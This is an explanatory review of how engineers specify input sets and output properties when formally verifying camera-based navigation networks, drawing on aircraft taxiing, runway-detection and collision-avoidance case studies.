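# Specifying properties and realistic perturbations for the verification of vision-based navigation networks

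## What is verified when a vehicle steers by camera

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Computer scientists developed it for ordinary software and later extended it to neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples. Some of these networks steer cars, drones and aircraft from camera images. To verify one, someone must first state what its output must be and for which images. These two choices make up the *specification*, and researchers disagree about both.

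Much of the pressure for proofs comes from aviation. Under DO-178C, the standard for software on commercial aircraft, testing is only one part of verification, because tests cannot show that errors are absent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that assurance of neural networks still often consists of little more than tests on held-out data. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the European and American aviation regulators ask in their first guidance on AI for verification against a formal specification and evidence of stable behaviour across the whole operational design domain. This domain is the set of declared conditions, such as light and weather, in which a system should work.

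### The loop from camera to vehicle

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera-steered vehicle as four linked parts. The camera records an image. The network uses the image to estimate the vehicle's state, for example its distance from the middle of the lane. A controller, often a short formula, turns the estimate into a steering command. The vehicle then moves, and the camera records a new image from the new position.

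This cycle is the *closed loop*, and the real state of the world when each image is taken is the *ground truth*. The loop matters because an error in one image may do no harm if the next estimate corrects it, but a run of small errors in the same direction can take a vehicle off the road. Some designs merge two of the parts. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, describes an experimental Nvidia car in which one network maps images directly to control commands.

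### Two tasks that recur

The first task is to keep an aircraft on the centreline as it rolls along a taxiway or runway. It is called TaxiNet, after a network that Boeing supplied to researchers at Berkeley. The network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's cross-track error and heading error. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) defines the cross-track error as the distance from the nose wheel to the centreline, negative to the left and positive to the right. The heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline.

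The criterion for success varies. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement was for the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) counts a failure only when the aircraft is more than 8 m off the line or more than 35 degrees off its heading.

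The network also varies widely in size. The version in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels and has about 100 layers and over two million parameters. Verification studies mostly use a far smaller one. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, shrinks the image to 8 × 16 pixels and trains a network with only 32 ReLUs (simple switching units, explained below), partly to make it small enough to verify.

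Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use the same setting: a simulated Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s at Grant County International Airport. Their controller is one line long. With *p* for the cross-track position in metres and θ for the heading error in degrees, the steering angle is

φ = −0.74*p* − 0.44θ.

An aircraft 2 m off the line and pointing straight along it therefore gets a command of about one and a half degrees back towards the line. If the network outputs −2 m instead of 2 m, the same formula steers the aircraft further from the line.

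The second task is finding a runway during landing. Pilots now rely on ground-based radio aids and GPS, and a camera could back these up or replace them. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents datasets for this task, describes a pipeline that detects the runway, estimates the aircraft's position and orientation relative to it, and then guides the aircraft. Some networks draw a box around the runway and others mark key points on it. In both cases, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) notes, a detection error carries into the later steps and can make their results wrong.

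### The verification query

A *verification query* has three parts: a network *f*, an *input set* X of images, and an *output property*, which is a condition A on the network's output. The query asks whether

*x* ∈ X ⟹ *f*(*x*) ∈ A,

that is, whether the output meets the condition for every image in the set. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a driving example. X holds the images from left-hand bends, A holds the steering values that turn the car left, and the query asks whether the network steers left in every such bend.

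A *verifier* is a program that tries to determine whether the property holds. It can prove the property, produce a *counterexample* (an image in X whose output breaks the condition), or give up and return "unknown". The field's yearly contest, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), sets a time limit for each query. It awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gives nothing for "unknown", and deducts 150 points for a wrong answer. The penalty is large because a verifier that sometimes proves false things is worse than none.

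Checking every image individually is infeasible, since even an 8 × 16 greyscale picture with 256 levels per pixel allows more than 10³⁰⁸ combinations. Verifiers instead pass whole ranges of values through the network at once, a method called *bound propagation*. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) illustrates this with a toy network that has two inputs, which can stand for two pixels. The network computes 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ and passes the result to a ReLU, a unit that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose *x*₁ lies in [0, 1] and *x*₂ in [2, 3].

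- Doubling *x*₁ gives the range [0, 2].
- Adding *x*₂ gives [0 + 2, 2 + 3] = [2, 5].
- The ReLU leaves positive numbers alone, so the output range is [2, 5].

Four additions and multiplications are enough to prove the property "the output is at least 1" for infinitely many inputs. The property "the output is at most 4" is false. The inputs (1, 3) are a counterexample because they give 5.

If one more step in the toy network subtracts 2*x*₁ from the ReLU's output, the two copies of 2*x*₁ cancel and the true output is *x*₂, which always lies in [2, 3]. The verifier computes [0, 5] instead. It stores a range of [2, 5] for the ReLU's output and [0, 2] for 2*x*₁, but not the fact that both depend on the same pixel, so its bounds have to include the smallest value of one combined with the largest value of the other.

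That range is an *over-approximation*, a larger, simpler set that contains the true one. The method is still *sound*, meaning that it never proves a false property, because whatever holds on all of [0, 5] also holds on [2, 3]. But it is not *complete*, meaning that it cannot always decide whether a property holds. For example, the true output is always at least 1, but the computed range extends down to 0, so the verifier returns "unknown".

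One fix is to split the input set. The same arithmetic gives [1, 4] both for *x*₁ in [0, 0.5] and for *x*₁ in [0.5, 1], so the proof that failed on the whole set succeeds on each half.

Another approach is to split on the ReLUs. The ReLU in the toy example was always on because its input stayed positive. If *x*₂ ranged over [−3, 1] instead, the sum would run from −3 to 3 and the ReLU could be on or off. Simple bounds then give only the output's range, [0, 3], and discard how the output depends on the input, a loss that *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) illustrates. A complete verifier can treat "on" and "off" as separate cases, each an easy linear problem. However, the number of cases can double with every ReLU, so even the small taxiing network, with 32 ReLUs, allows over four billion combinations.

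Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the general problem is NP-complete, so all known methods can take a very long time in the worst case. In practice their solver did much better, and splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines fast bounds with splitting.

Scale still limits verification. The 2026 competition includes queries on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) shrinks its runway photographs to 32 × 32 pixels so that verifiers can handle them.

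### Why the specification is hard to write

The best-known success of neural network verification involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 small networks to choose among five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. Each network takes five numbers as input rather than a camera image: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores each piece of advice, and the system follows the one with the lowest score.

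An engineer can write requirements for such a network directly in feet and radians. One of the ten properties that Guy Katz and colleagues checked covers another aircraft approaching almost head-on. It applies when that aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and pointing back towards one's own, with both flying faster than 950 feet per second. Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, and the solver proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied. Another property took 50 hours on a single network. The 2026 competition allows six hours in total for its 186 ACAS Xu queries.

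Nobody knows how to write the input set for a network that steers by camera. A range of positions and headings for a taxiing aircraft is as easy to state as a range of distances in ACAS Xu, but the aircraft's network receives 128 pixel values instead of a position. To write the input set, one would "need to define all images in pixel space that look like a runway," as Sydney Katz and colleagues put it.

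A network used to pick out those images would itself need to be verified. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) makes the more general point that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, because the standard is what a human would see. Seshia and colleagues call a specification for such tasks very hard to write, if not impossible.

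Even deciding whether an image contains a runway requires a rule. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* counts a runway as present when it fills more than 25 pixels of the downscaled image and absent when it fills less than one, and excludes images in between. This is a sensible way to get clean training labels, but it leaves out the distant, barely visible runways for which a pilot might most want a guarantee.

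An input set can omit images that will occur or include images that no camera will ever record. Sydney Katz and colleagues object to sets built only from pixel noise because they omit skid marks on the runway and changes in lighting. A proof over such a set remains true but does not cover the missing cases. If the set includes impossible images, a counterexample among them is a false alarm. This is worse than the false alarm in the toy example, because finer arithmetic removes a verifier's slack but cannot remove an impossible image that the specification allows.

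Output properties also fail in two ways, and ACAS Xu shows both, even though its inputs are easy to describe. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below 1,500 when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This is weak because the system chooses the action with the lowest score, and a needless turn could still score lower.

A second property requires that in similar conditions "clear of conflict" never gets the worst of the five scores. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, although it seems a weak requirement. Guy Katz and colleagues report that the failures were later found to be acceptable behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the property was too strong. Experts in collision avoidance can thus misjudge a property over just five physical quantities, which lends some support to Albarghouthi's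 argument that specification is harder than verification.

### The rival answers

Most proposals concern the input set. In the oldest, the set contains every image whose pixels differ from those of a recorded image by at most a small amount, and the output must stay the same or nearly so (*local robustness*). In a second, the set contains versions of the recorded image altered by physical changes, such as the brightness shifts, rotations and motion blur that Parameshwaran and Wang use, or by moving the camera.

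A third approach starts from the vehicle's position and computes the images that the camera could record there, either by exact geometry or with an *image generator*, a network that draws the view. Sydney Katz and colleagues used a generator, and so does the competition's taxiing benchmark. The benchmark joins the generator to the controller, so the verifier works with four inputs, none of them pixels. A fourth approach allows any change that would not alter what a person sees. Huang and colleagues assume that the regions they search contain only such changes.

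Another proposal starts with a safety requirement for the whole vehicle, such as "never leave the taxiway", which is easy to state, and derives from it how accurate the network's estimates need to be. Mitra and colleagues call this accuracy requirement a *perception contract*. In the last proposal, which is closest to how regulators think, the developer declares the operating conditions in advance and then shows that the network meets its requirements throughout them.

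## What the network's output should be required to do

The same network can pass under one output property and fail under another. Take the taxiing network. Let *f*(*x*) be its estimate of the cross-track error for an image *x*, *s*(*x*) the true value, *x*₀ a recorded image and δ a tolerance in metres. Six forms of requirement compete, and each must hold for every image in the set:

- the same answer as before: *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*₀)
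- an answer near the first one: |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)| ≤ δ
- an answer near the ground truth: |*f*(*x*) − *s*(*x*)| ≤ δ
- a relation between scene and output: φ(*x*) ⟹ *f*(*x*) ∈ A, where φ might be "the road bends right" and A all waypoints that are not far to the left
- monotonicity: *s*(*x*) ≤ *s*(*x*′) ⟹ *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′)
- permission to abstain: *f*(*x*) = "no answer", or |*f*(*x*) − *s*(*x*)| ≤ δ

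In their 2018 survey, Seshia and colleagues sorted such requirements by meaning. *Input-output robustness* covers requirements for the same or a similar answer. *Input-output relations* work like preconditions and postconditions in ordinary programming. If P(*x*) holds for the input, then Q(*x*, *y*) must hold for the input and output together. A rule about bends in the road fits in this class, as does closeness to the ground truth, provided someone can supply *s*(*x*). Monotonicity has its own class, as does *semantic invariance*, which divides the images into groups and requires a single answer within each group. For example, a car detector should give the same answer wherever the car is in the picture. The survey has no class for abstention.

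The survey also distinguishes requirements by how many runs of the network it takes to expose a violation. One run is enough for closeness to the ground truth, and also for local robustness, because *f*(*x*₀) is a fixed number that can be computed beforehand. Monotonicity takes two runs, as does *global robustness*, which requires similar outputs for every pair of similar images. For these two properties, a verifier must reason about two copies of the network at once. The competition's older file format could not express such queries, but Ladner and colleagues report that the version released in 2026 can.

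### The same answer or the correct one

A network that outputs zero for both position and heading on every image satisfies any requirement that its output stay the same under perturbation, but it is useless because the controller would never steer.

A requirement can just as easily reject a correct network. Suppose the recorded image shows the view from 1 m right of the centreline, and the input set also includes the view from 2 m. The correct estimate rises from 1 m to 2 m, so a network that gets both views right violates a requirement to stay within 0.5 m of its estimate for the recorded image. A better verifier will not help, because the counterexample is genuine and the requirement is wrong. If an engineer retrains the network until the proof succeeds, it will learn to ignore the sideways movement it is supposed to measure.

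In some cases, the network's original output can still be used in place of the true value. If the original estimate is wrong by *e*, the output may drift by up to δ, and the true value changes by *m*, the final error is at most *e* + δ + *m*. With *e* = 0.2 m and δ = 0.5 m, a change in brightness (*m* = 0) leaves an error of at most 0.7 m, so the stability requirement also bounds accuracy. If the aircraft can also shift by 1 m, the bound rises to 1.7 m. The bound also depends on measuring *e*, because a network that is consistently wrong by 3 m still passes the stability requirement.

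A given set of images can be paired with requirements other than an unchanged output. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) splits a robustness claim into three separate parts: which changed inputs are admissible, how far they may lie from the original, and what behaviour counts as a failure. A failure could be defined, for example, as any difference in the output or as a numerical measure of error exceeding a limit.

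Requiring the output to be close to the ground truth avoids passing a constant network or wrongly failing an accurate one, but someone has to know *s*(*x*) for every image in the set, including those that nobody recorded. If the images come from a generator that starts from the vehicle's position, that position serves as the ground truth. In one of the competition's benchmarks, for example, a generator draws an image for a stated distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate agrees with the stated distance.

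To keep the query simple, the benchmark gives a small range of true distances and a slightly larger range of permitted estimates with the same centre. The permitted error can therefore be larger than the margin between the two ranges. For example, if the true distance lies between 1.0 and 1.2 m and the estimate may lie between 0.9 and 1.3 m, the margin is 0.1 m on each side, but an estimate of 1.3 m passes when the true distance is 1.0 m, an error of 0.3 m. Smaller ranges reduce the problem but require more queries.

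The property also needs the right reference value. Another benchmark requires the taxiing controller's output to stay within a margin of a linear formula in the aircraft's position and heading. The formula approximates the network itself, so this is a sensible way to check the approximation, but a network that steers the wrong way will pass if the formula has the same error.

Seshia and colleagues come near to a requirement of correctness with what they call *semantic robustness*, which compares scenes instead of pixels. If R(*s*) is the image rendered from scene *s*, the requirement is

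*s* ≈ *s*′ ⟹ *f*(R(*s*)) ≈ *f*(R(*s*′)).

A correct position estimator can satisfy this property, because a small move changes the right answer only a little. A network that always gives the same output also satisfies it. When *s* is the position, replacing the property's conclusion with |*f*(R(*s*)) − *s*| ≤ δ excludes the constant network.

### Labels, steering commands and boxes

For a classifier, it is often enough to require that the label stay the same when the image is perturbed. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest, so the property is that the original class's score stays above all the others. If the original label was correct and the perturbation does not alter the object, the unchanged label is still correct.

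Setting a requirement for a steering command is harder, because the correct value changes with the vehicle's position. Under the taxiing controller's formula, a sideways shift of 1 m changes the correct command by 0.74 degrees. A tolerance around the correct value can also allow the most serious error, which is steering the wrong way. An aircraft 2 m right of the line and pointing along it needs a command of −1.48 degrees, so a tolerance of 2 degrees would permit +0.52 degrees, which steers it further from the line. The cruder requirement that the aircraft steer left would rule out this error.

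A runway detector outputs a box, and the usual measure of a box is its *intersection over union* (IoU). This is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, working at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, turned it into an output property:

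min IoU(predicted box, true box) ≥ *t*, taken over all images in the input set.

Existing verifiers can find a range for each of the predicted box's four edges. Turning those ranges into a bound on the overlap is the new step, because IoU is not a linear function. Suppose the true box measures 10 by 10 pixels and each predicted edge may be off by one pixel either way. Applying range arithmetic to each part of the formula gives a shared area between 64 and 100 and a combined area between 64 and 180. The overlap could then be as low as 64/180, or about 0.36. As in the toy network, this bound is loose because no single box gives both extremes.

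Cohen and colleagues noticed that the overlap never falls when one edge moves towards its true position. The overlap is therefore lowest when each of the four edges is at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 boxes to check. In the example, the 8 by 8 box has the lowest overlap, 64/100. This bound is above a threshold of 0.5, so the proof succeeds, whereas it fails with the first bound.

They tested this on 40 synthetic images of approaches to Reykjavik's domestic airport, also with a threshold of 0.5. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.0004, the exact bound certified 97.2% of the boxes and plain range arithmetic certified 25.0%. When the allowed change was doubled, the figures fell to 27.8% and zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one grey level.

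The method assumes that the perturbation does not move the true box, which holds for changes in noise, brightness and contrast but not for camera movement. The test network also outputs only one box, so Cohen and colleagues did not have to decide which of several candidate boxes to evaluate. They do not specify what overlap threshold to require or from what distance. This matters in practice because their network became unstable far from the runway, where a very small brightness change could reduce the guaranteed overlap to 0.34.

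Overlap may also be the wrong measure. In the landing design discussed above, the predicted box determines which part of the image is cut out for a second network, which then finds the runway's corners. A box that lies inside the true box and covers half of it scores 0.5, and so does a box of twice the area that contains all of it, but only the smaller box can cut off the corners. For this use, a better property might be that the predicted box contains the true one and is not too large. Verifiers can handle this property directly because it only sets limits on the box's four edges.

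Some detector properties don't constrain a box's location. *ROSAR* (2024), which deals with sonar images, defines a violation as a box's score falling below a threshold or its class changing, so a box that moved off the object but kept its class and a high enough score would still satisfy the property.

### Keypoints that feed a position calculation

When a landing system uses keypoints instead of a box, the important requirement is on the position calculated from them, in metres and degrees, but the network's output is in pixels. In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, a project of Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) converted the position requirement into a permitted error for each keypoint, based on how sensitive the position is to that keypoint. The network scores each pixel as a possible keypoint location,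 so they treated each pixel as a class and required the highest score to fall on a permitted pixel. Ordinary verifiers accept a requirement in this form.

Separate limits on each corner's error are much stricter than necessary. Suppose a system estimates distance from the runway's apparent width, which may be wrong by at most 2 pixels. Each of the two corners may then be off by only 1 pixel, because the errors could be in opposite directions. A detector that places both corners 3 pixels too far right would fail these limits even though it gets the width exactly right.

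Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, therefore put one joint condition on all the keypoints. If *v* lists the predicted coordinates and *v*\* the true ones, the requirement is

P(*v* − *v*\*) ≤ *b*,

where the matrix P and the vector *b* encode the permitted combinations of error. They tried it on photographs of a parked aeroplane with 23 keypoints, into which they pasted objects such as people and vehicles. The table gives the results for one object that does not overlap the aeroplane. The full limits allow errors of 10 degrees about each axis and of 4, 4 and 20 m in position.

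| Permitted error | Proved with joint condition | Proved with separate limits | No failure in 100 random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full limits | 199 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Half | 196 of 198 | 0 of 198 | 198 of 198 |
| One fifth | 136 of 190 | 0 of 190 | 190 of 190 |
| One tenth | 10 of 97 | 0 of 97 | 86 of 97 |

The joint condition is clearly better, but it also fails when the limits are tight, and landing needs tight limits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* reports that, for a typical approach, keypoint errors of more than two pixels can put the estimated position out by hundreds of metres. Luo and Liu attribute the gap between the proved and sampled results to the verifier's over-approximation. Their pixel limits also come from a linear approximation of the position calculation, so a proof guarantees that the keypoints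 stay within those limits but only approximately bounds the position error in metres.

Sometimes it is best for the system to give no output. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) adapted a check that GPS receivers use to find faulty satellite signals. Their network predicts the four runway corners and an uncertainty for each. The system finds the aircraft position that best fits the predicted corners, calculates where the corners would appear from that position, and compares those locations with the predictions. If the mismatch is large relative to the predicted uncertainties, the system rejects all four corner predictions.

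In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The check caught the error because no aircraft position fits such a runway. It also clearly separated normal predictions from ones in which the researchers had introduced the same error by hand. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect perfectly correlated errors, in which all four corners shift together in a way that matches another aircraft position.

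Consistency therefore cannot replace accuracy in the property, which should require the system to either reject an image or give an answer within δ of the truth. A system that rejects every image would satisfy this property, so the specification should also require a minimum rate of answers under the conditions in which the system is supposed to work.

### Learning the scene condition from examples

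The property "if the road bends right, the waypoint is not far left" requires no measured ground truth, only a way to tell which images show a right-hand bend. Nobody can write that condition in terms of pixel values. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues proposed learning it.

Split the network into early layers *k* and late layers *g*, so that *f*(*x*) = *g*(*k*(*x*)). People label training images according to whether the road bends strongly to the right. A small classifier *h* then learns to reproduce the labels, but it reads the internal values *k*(*x*) instead of the image. The verifier has to prove that

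for every *v* ∈ S: *h*(*v*) = 1 ⟹ *g*(*v*) is not far left,

where S is a set of internal values. Because *h* and *g* both start from *v*, the verifier can ignore the early layers, which contain most of the network.

If S covers everything that arbitrary pixels could produce, the verifier finds counterexamples that experts reject, such as images without texture. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the network's internal values on the training images and limited S to a region enclosing them. If one unit's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, that became its range. Ranges alone were often too loose, so they sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring units. The proof then holds only while the network's internal values stay inside this region, so a monitor must check them during driving and warn when they leave it.

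The researchers tested the method on an Audi network that computes the next waypoint and orientation and serves as a standby for a conventional system. The images came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes. They proved, subject to the monitor, that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but they could not prove that it never suggests going straight on in such a bend. They suspected that the network itself was at fault. For some conditions, the method did not reach the proof stage. A classifier for traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because the late layers had discarded information that isn't needed to compute the waypoint.

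The classifier can also be wrong. A falsely reported bend only gives the verifier more to prove, but a missed bend leaves that image out of the proof. Cheng and colleagues call the probability of such a miss γ and claim a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided that the training examples are themselves safe. This figure can make the system look safer than it is, because γ measures misses as a share of all images, not as a share of bends. Suppose 5% of images show a strong right bend and the classifier misses a fifth of them. Then γ is 1% and the guarantee holds with probability 99%, even though the proof leaves out one in five strong right bends.

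The images that the proof omits may also be the dangerous ones, because the classifier and the waypoint depend on the same internal values. If the early layers encode a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, the classifier is likely to output "no right bend" for the same images that make the network steer left, and the proof will not cover the failure.

### Getting the order right

Monotonicity asks for even less: the output must move in the right direction, or at least not in the wrong one. The largest recent trial comes from an airborne wildfire detector. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, took a pair of infrared frames, added a fire signal *t* to the second one, *b*, and multiplied the signal by a factor α. Leaving out the unchanged first frame, their requirement was

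*f*(*b* + α*t*) ≥ *f*(*b* + *t*) for all α from 1 to 2.

A stronger fire must not score lower than the original one. This is weaker than full monotonicity, since the score may rise and fall as long as it never drops below its starting value. It is also easier to check, because the verifier varies only one number and compares the score with a fixed value. The verifier settled all 2,011 cases within five minutes each, and the property held in 56.39% of them.

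The failure rate is strikingly high for such a natural requirement, but a counterexample is not necessarily a missed fire, because the score can dip and still be far above the alarm threshold. Refaeli and colleagues also tested a requirement closer to the detector's purpose, that the score stays above the threshold for every permitted fire position, blur and intensity. The verifier proved this in 548 cases, found counterexamples in 212 and ran out of time in 1,251. A detector that always raises the alarm would meet both requirements. The developers control false alarms separately, by setting the threshold from flight recordings without fires.

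For a taxiing aircraft, a monotonicity requirement would catch a network that confuses left and right, but not one that places the aircraft 3 m too far left in every image, because a constant error doesn't change the order of the position estimates.

### Tests for an output property

An engineer can test an output property before running any verifier, by asking how some imaginary networks would fare.

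- A constant network should fail at least one query. Closeness to the ground truth ensures this only if the true value varies by more than 2δ across the queries, since otherwise a constant in the middle of the range passes them all.
- A perfect estimator, with *f*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) for every image, should pass every query. If it fails, either the property is wrong or it does not suit the input set.
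- A perfect estimator with a fixed error added should fail once the error is more than the next component can tolerate. How much that is depends on the safety of the whole vehicle.
- A network that always abstains, or always raises the alarm, should fail.

The reference must also come from outside the network under test. It can be a measured position, the position from which the image was computed, or a person's label for the image. Cheng and colleagues' condition starts from human labels, but the proof relies on a classifier whose only input is the output of the network's own early layers.

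## Small pixel changes as the minimum requirement

A *pixel-norm ball*, the oldest kind of input set, contains all images whose pixels differ only slightly from those of one recorded image. The *norm* measures the distance between two images, and the *radius*, ε, is the largest distance allowed. The idea spread after researchers discovered in 2013 that changes too faint for people to see could make accurate image classifiers give wrong answers. A driver would treat two images that look identical as the same road, so a network should too.

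### Local robustness for labels and for numbers

For a classifier *F* and a recorded image *x*₀, local robustness means that

‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ ε ⟹ *F*(*x*) = *F*(*x*₀),

where ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ is the distance between the two images. For a *regression* network, which outputs a number such as a position or a steering angle, the output only has to stay within the tolerance δ:

‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ ε ⟹ |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)| ≤ δ.

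The engineer has to choose two numbers in unrelated units, ε in pixel brightness and δ in metres or degrees. A stricter version, *Lipschitz robustness*, links them by requiring |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*₀‖, so the smaller the change in the image, the smaller the change allowed in the output. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) uses both versions for a drone's controller.

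A network that meets the Lipschitz condition also meets the ordinary one with δ = *L*ε, but the reverse does not hold. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues tested both conditions on small classifiers of clothing and traffic signs in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021). When they trained the networks towards the Lipschitz condition, a verifier proved the ordinary condition for 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the signs, compared with 0.5% and 0% after normal training. No network met the Lipschitz condition for any image. However, the Lipschitz condition they tested was stricter. With ε = 0.1, it allowed the output to move by at most 1, while the ordinary condition allowed 10.

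Casadio and colleagues also show that the label version gives misleading results when a network's low confidence is justified. If a small pixel change lowers the probability of the leading class from 51% to 49%, the label flips even though the output has barely moved. Yet the network passes if that probability jumps from 51% to 91%, because the label stays the same. Low confidence is justified, for example, when a distant runway fills only a few pixels.

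### What each norm allows

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes four common norms. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the Manhattan norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L₀ norm is the number of changed pixels. The table applies them to a 112 × 112 image (12,544 pixels) with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

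| Change to the image | Maximum | Euclidean | Manhattan | L₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel brightened by 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.12 | 125.44 | 12,544 |
| One pixel turned from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the maximum norm, the single white pixel is a hundred times larger a change than the overall brightening, but it is the smaller change under the other three norms. A proof under one norm can therefore guarantee little under another. A theorem in *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) implies that a proof for radius 1 under the Euclidean norm covers independent changes to every pixel of this image only if each change is at most 1/112, or about 0.009.

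Most verification work uses the maximum norm, partly out of habit. Meng and colleagues trace its popularity to an early attack that shifts pixels by a fixed ε, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) adopts it "following other research". The norm also suits verification tools because it gives each pixel its own range, and bound propagation starts from these ranges.

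The L₀ norm models dead pixels or specks of dirt more closely, but robustness under it is harder to verify because there are about 330 billion ways to choose three pixels from a 112 × 112 image, and each chosen pixel may take any value. *FocusBranch* (2026) proved robustness in 99.8% of its candidate cases when three pixels could change and in 86.6% when five could.

### The case for a minimum

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend the use of the pixel-norm ball at length. They regard robustness inside it as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, but do not claim that it makes a network safe.

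Ideally, a network would give the same answer for all images with the same meaning, but Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can specify this requirement formally. One could train a second network to classify whether two images are similar, but any proof would then depend on that network's output, and an attacker could fool both networks at once. Pixel distance is a crude substitute, but it is a formula that an attacker cannot fool.

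They also argue that robustness to small pixel changes supports other kinds of robustness. A rotated photograph usually lies far outside any small ball around the original, but researchers can verify rotations with similar methods by bounding the angle instead of the pixel changes. This requires a separate proof, since a proof for pixel changes up to ε = 0.01 does not cover a rotation of five degrees. Mangal and colleagues also cite experiments in which better robustness to pixel changes came with better robustness to other changes, which is some evidence of a direct benefit.

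Their most relevant claim for vehicles is that robustness can make the whole system safer. They point out that more accurate networks allow stronger safety proofs for camera-guided systems, and that networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on the images where they are robust. These two observations suggest that the claim is true but do not test it directly.

Mangal and colleagues themselves quote the main objection, which is that the ball of allowed pixel changes is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because real attackers and real conditions are not limited to tiny pixel changes. Even moving the camera slightly changes the image by more than the ball allows. It is too strong because it assumes that someone can control every pixel separately.

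Calling the requirement a minimum answers the first half. They answer the second half less directly, by arguing that a network whose output depends on a meaningless pattern has learned the wrong features, much like a classifier that recognises dogs by their tennis balls. On this view, the failure matters even if nobody could produce the pattern.

That is a good reason to improve the network but a weaker reason to reject it. A requirement is a minimum only if every acceptable network meets it. A network that fails only when thousands of pixels change in a coordinated way might steer safely throughout its working life if no attacker can reach the camera feed. Whether robustness within the ball is a minimum requirement therefore depends on the ball's radius and on whether the specification has to cover attackers.

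The argument also fits classifiers better than steering networks. Mangal and colleagues discuss only classifiers, because the definition of robustness for continuous outputs depends on the application. Their main theorem assumes that images of different classes are at least 2ε apart. Under that assumption, a network's accuracy under any attack inside the ball is at least the share of images that it classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust.

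Positions have no such gap between them. Suppose the views from 1.0 m and 1.3 m off the centreline differ by at most 2ε in every pixel. The image halfway between them is then within ε of both. If the network is locally robust around both views, its estimate for the halfway image is within δ of its estimates for the two views, so those two estimates differ by at most 2δ. A network that gets both positions right can therefore pass only if δ is at least 0.15 m. Any larger ε brings in views from positions farther apart and needs a larger δ.

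### Later criticism

Since 2023, critics have focused more on what users can conclude from a proof about the ball. Cullen and colleagues argue that it gives the distance to the nearest image with a different answer, which is not necessarily a wrong one. If the network has already misread the original image, the proof shows only that it gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball.

This is compatible with another theorem in the 2023 paper, though the two seem to conflict. The theorem states that if a system answers only when it can prove robustness around the incoming image, none of its answers results from an attack. It assumes that the attacker stays within the proved radius. If an attacker changes pixels by 0.05 and the system checks a radius of 0.01 around the altered image, the check can succeed and the system can accept a wrong answer.

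Cullen and colleagues add that a radius means little without context, since a ball of radius 2 might contain every other image in a dataset or none of them. They fear that words like "guarantee" will make users careless about other protections.
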